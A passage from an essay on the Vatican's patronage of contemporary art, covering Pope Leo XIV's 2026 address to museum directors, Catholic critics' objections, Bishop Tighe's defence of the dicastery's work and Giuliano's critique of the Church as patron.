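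On Instagram, Hunt praised the second version as "refreshingly confident and certainly different" from the usual commentary (Harris, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV addresses international museum directors at the Vatican*). Hollein wrote that Leo had spoken profoundly about art, museums and memory. Neither museum director announced anything to do with the alliance.

By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the October address had led to a new commission, fund, prize or meeting, and the alliance still consisted of work the dicastery was doing before it. ArtCut's exhibitions in Milan, Lisbon and Luanda were due to open after the address, but the dicastery had published their dates in August. Two months is a short time to organise an exhibition, so the lack of announcements doesn't show that Leo's appeal was empty.

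### Catholic doubts, Giuliano's essay and the officials' answer

Catholic critics have mostly complained that the dicastery's art isn't Catholic enough. Studio Matters' *Francis, the Venice Biennale, and the Vacuum of Belief* called the prison pavilion "devoid of anything that might be called a Christian aesthetic" and hoped that Francis would be the last pope to tour the Biennale. "Devoid" goes too far, because the curators compared Cattelan's image of dirty feet with Andrea Mantegna's painting of the dead Christ and Caravaggio's barefoot pilgrims, and visiting prisoners is one of the works of mercy in Matthew's Gospel. But a visitor who didn't know those paintings might not see anything Christian in the feet.

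Other critics objected to the people the Vatican chose. In September 2025 Leo made Perrella the first woman president of the Virtuosi al Pantheon, a papal academy of art and literature dating from the sixteenth century. She is not a practising Catholic. Conservative news sites pointed to an exhibition of sexually explicit photographs at a museum she had directed, and to a post she wrote supporting an anti-discrimination bill that Italy's bishops opposed. Perrella told the National Catholic Register that the complaints were "strange" and that Tolentino de Mendonça had told her not to worry. The cardinal did not respond to the paper's request for comment.

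A milder worry is that the Vatican's projects do little for artists who work for churches. In November 2026, The Catholic Herald's *Giving sacred art a future* (2026) argued that the future of sacred art depends on Catholics' willingness to believe in living artists and nurture them. Four days earlier, McCabe's *Can the Catholic Church recover its historic role as a patron* (2026) had called encountering God through art an essential part of the Church's present faith. Ravasi said in 2013 that art for worship would eventually be an aim, but apart from the ten chapels of 2018, the dicastery's best-known projects have been for exhibitions. In the dicastery's defence, bishops and parishes commission most of the art in churches.

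Bishop Paul Tighe, the secretary of the dicastery's culture section, gave the official case for this work in July 2026. Adibuah, in *Explaining the Vatican’s engagement with contemporary art*, quotes him as saying that artists "have their fingers on the pulse of humanity" and that the Church learns from them as well as inspiring them. He acknowledged that their language is "sometimes strange, sometimes difficult". He said the Biennale attracts many younger people who probably have little to do with religion, and compared it with sport, which he said engages more people than faith does on any given Sunday.

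This answers Riva and Studio Matters well, because a Church that wants to meet people who don't go to church has to go where they are. It is less reassuring for artists. If the Biennale is useful mainly for its crowd, art is there to start a conversation about something else. Saldaña noticed this in 2024, when she compared working with the Holy See to working with "a brand that sponsors your content".

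Giuliano looks at the Church's patronage from outside in an e-flux article of 11 November 2026. After discussing Leo's October speech and Paul VI, she considers Jesus's words to Peter, "on this rock I will build my Church". She writes that the rock can stand for faith, a relationship with something that nobody can guarantee or possess, or for an institution that has outlasted empires through continuity and "forms of ownership". She thinks the tension between the two has never been resolved. She then discusses Leo's election and choice of name under the heading "Defining the Human", a subject she had already raised in her criticism of Paul VI's homily.

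A patron acting on faith commissions an artist without knowing what the result will be, while an owner has already decided what the work should express. The Vatican has often commissioned art on faith. It didn't approve the designs in 2013, it hired Maurizio Cattelan, who had made a sculpture of a pope struck down by a meteorite, and it has repeatedly chosen artists without asking what they believe.

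But the Vatican has also set the themes, choosing Genesis in 2013, human rights in 2024 and hope in 2025. ArtCut fits Giuliano's worry best, because its announcement is based on the premise that machines lack something human beings have, which artists are invited to help safeguard. An artist who suspected that the line between people and machines was less clear could presumably take part, but would be disputing that premise. Herndon and Dryhurst, who took part in a Venice pavilion about listening, are the closest the Vatican has come to commissioning such an artist.

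Tighe would presumably reply that the Church is there to learn. That claim is hard to judge without an example of an artist teaching the Church something about human beings that it didn't already believe, and Tighe didn't give one. Perrella came closer when she said that the prison exhibition had made her think about art and prison conditions "from a different foundation", but she was speaking as a visitor, not for the Church.
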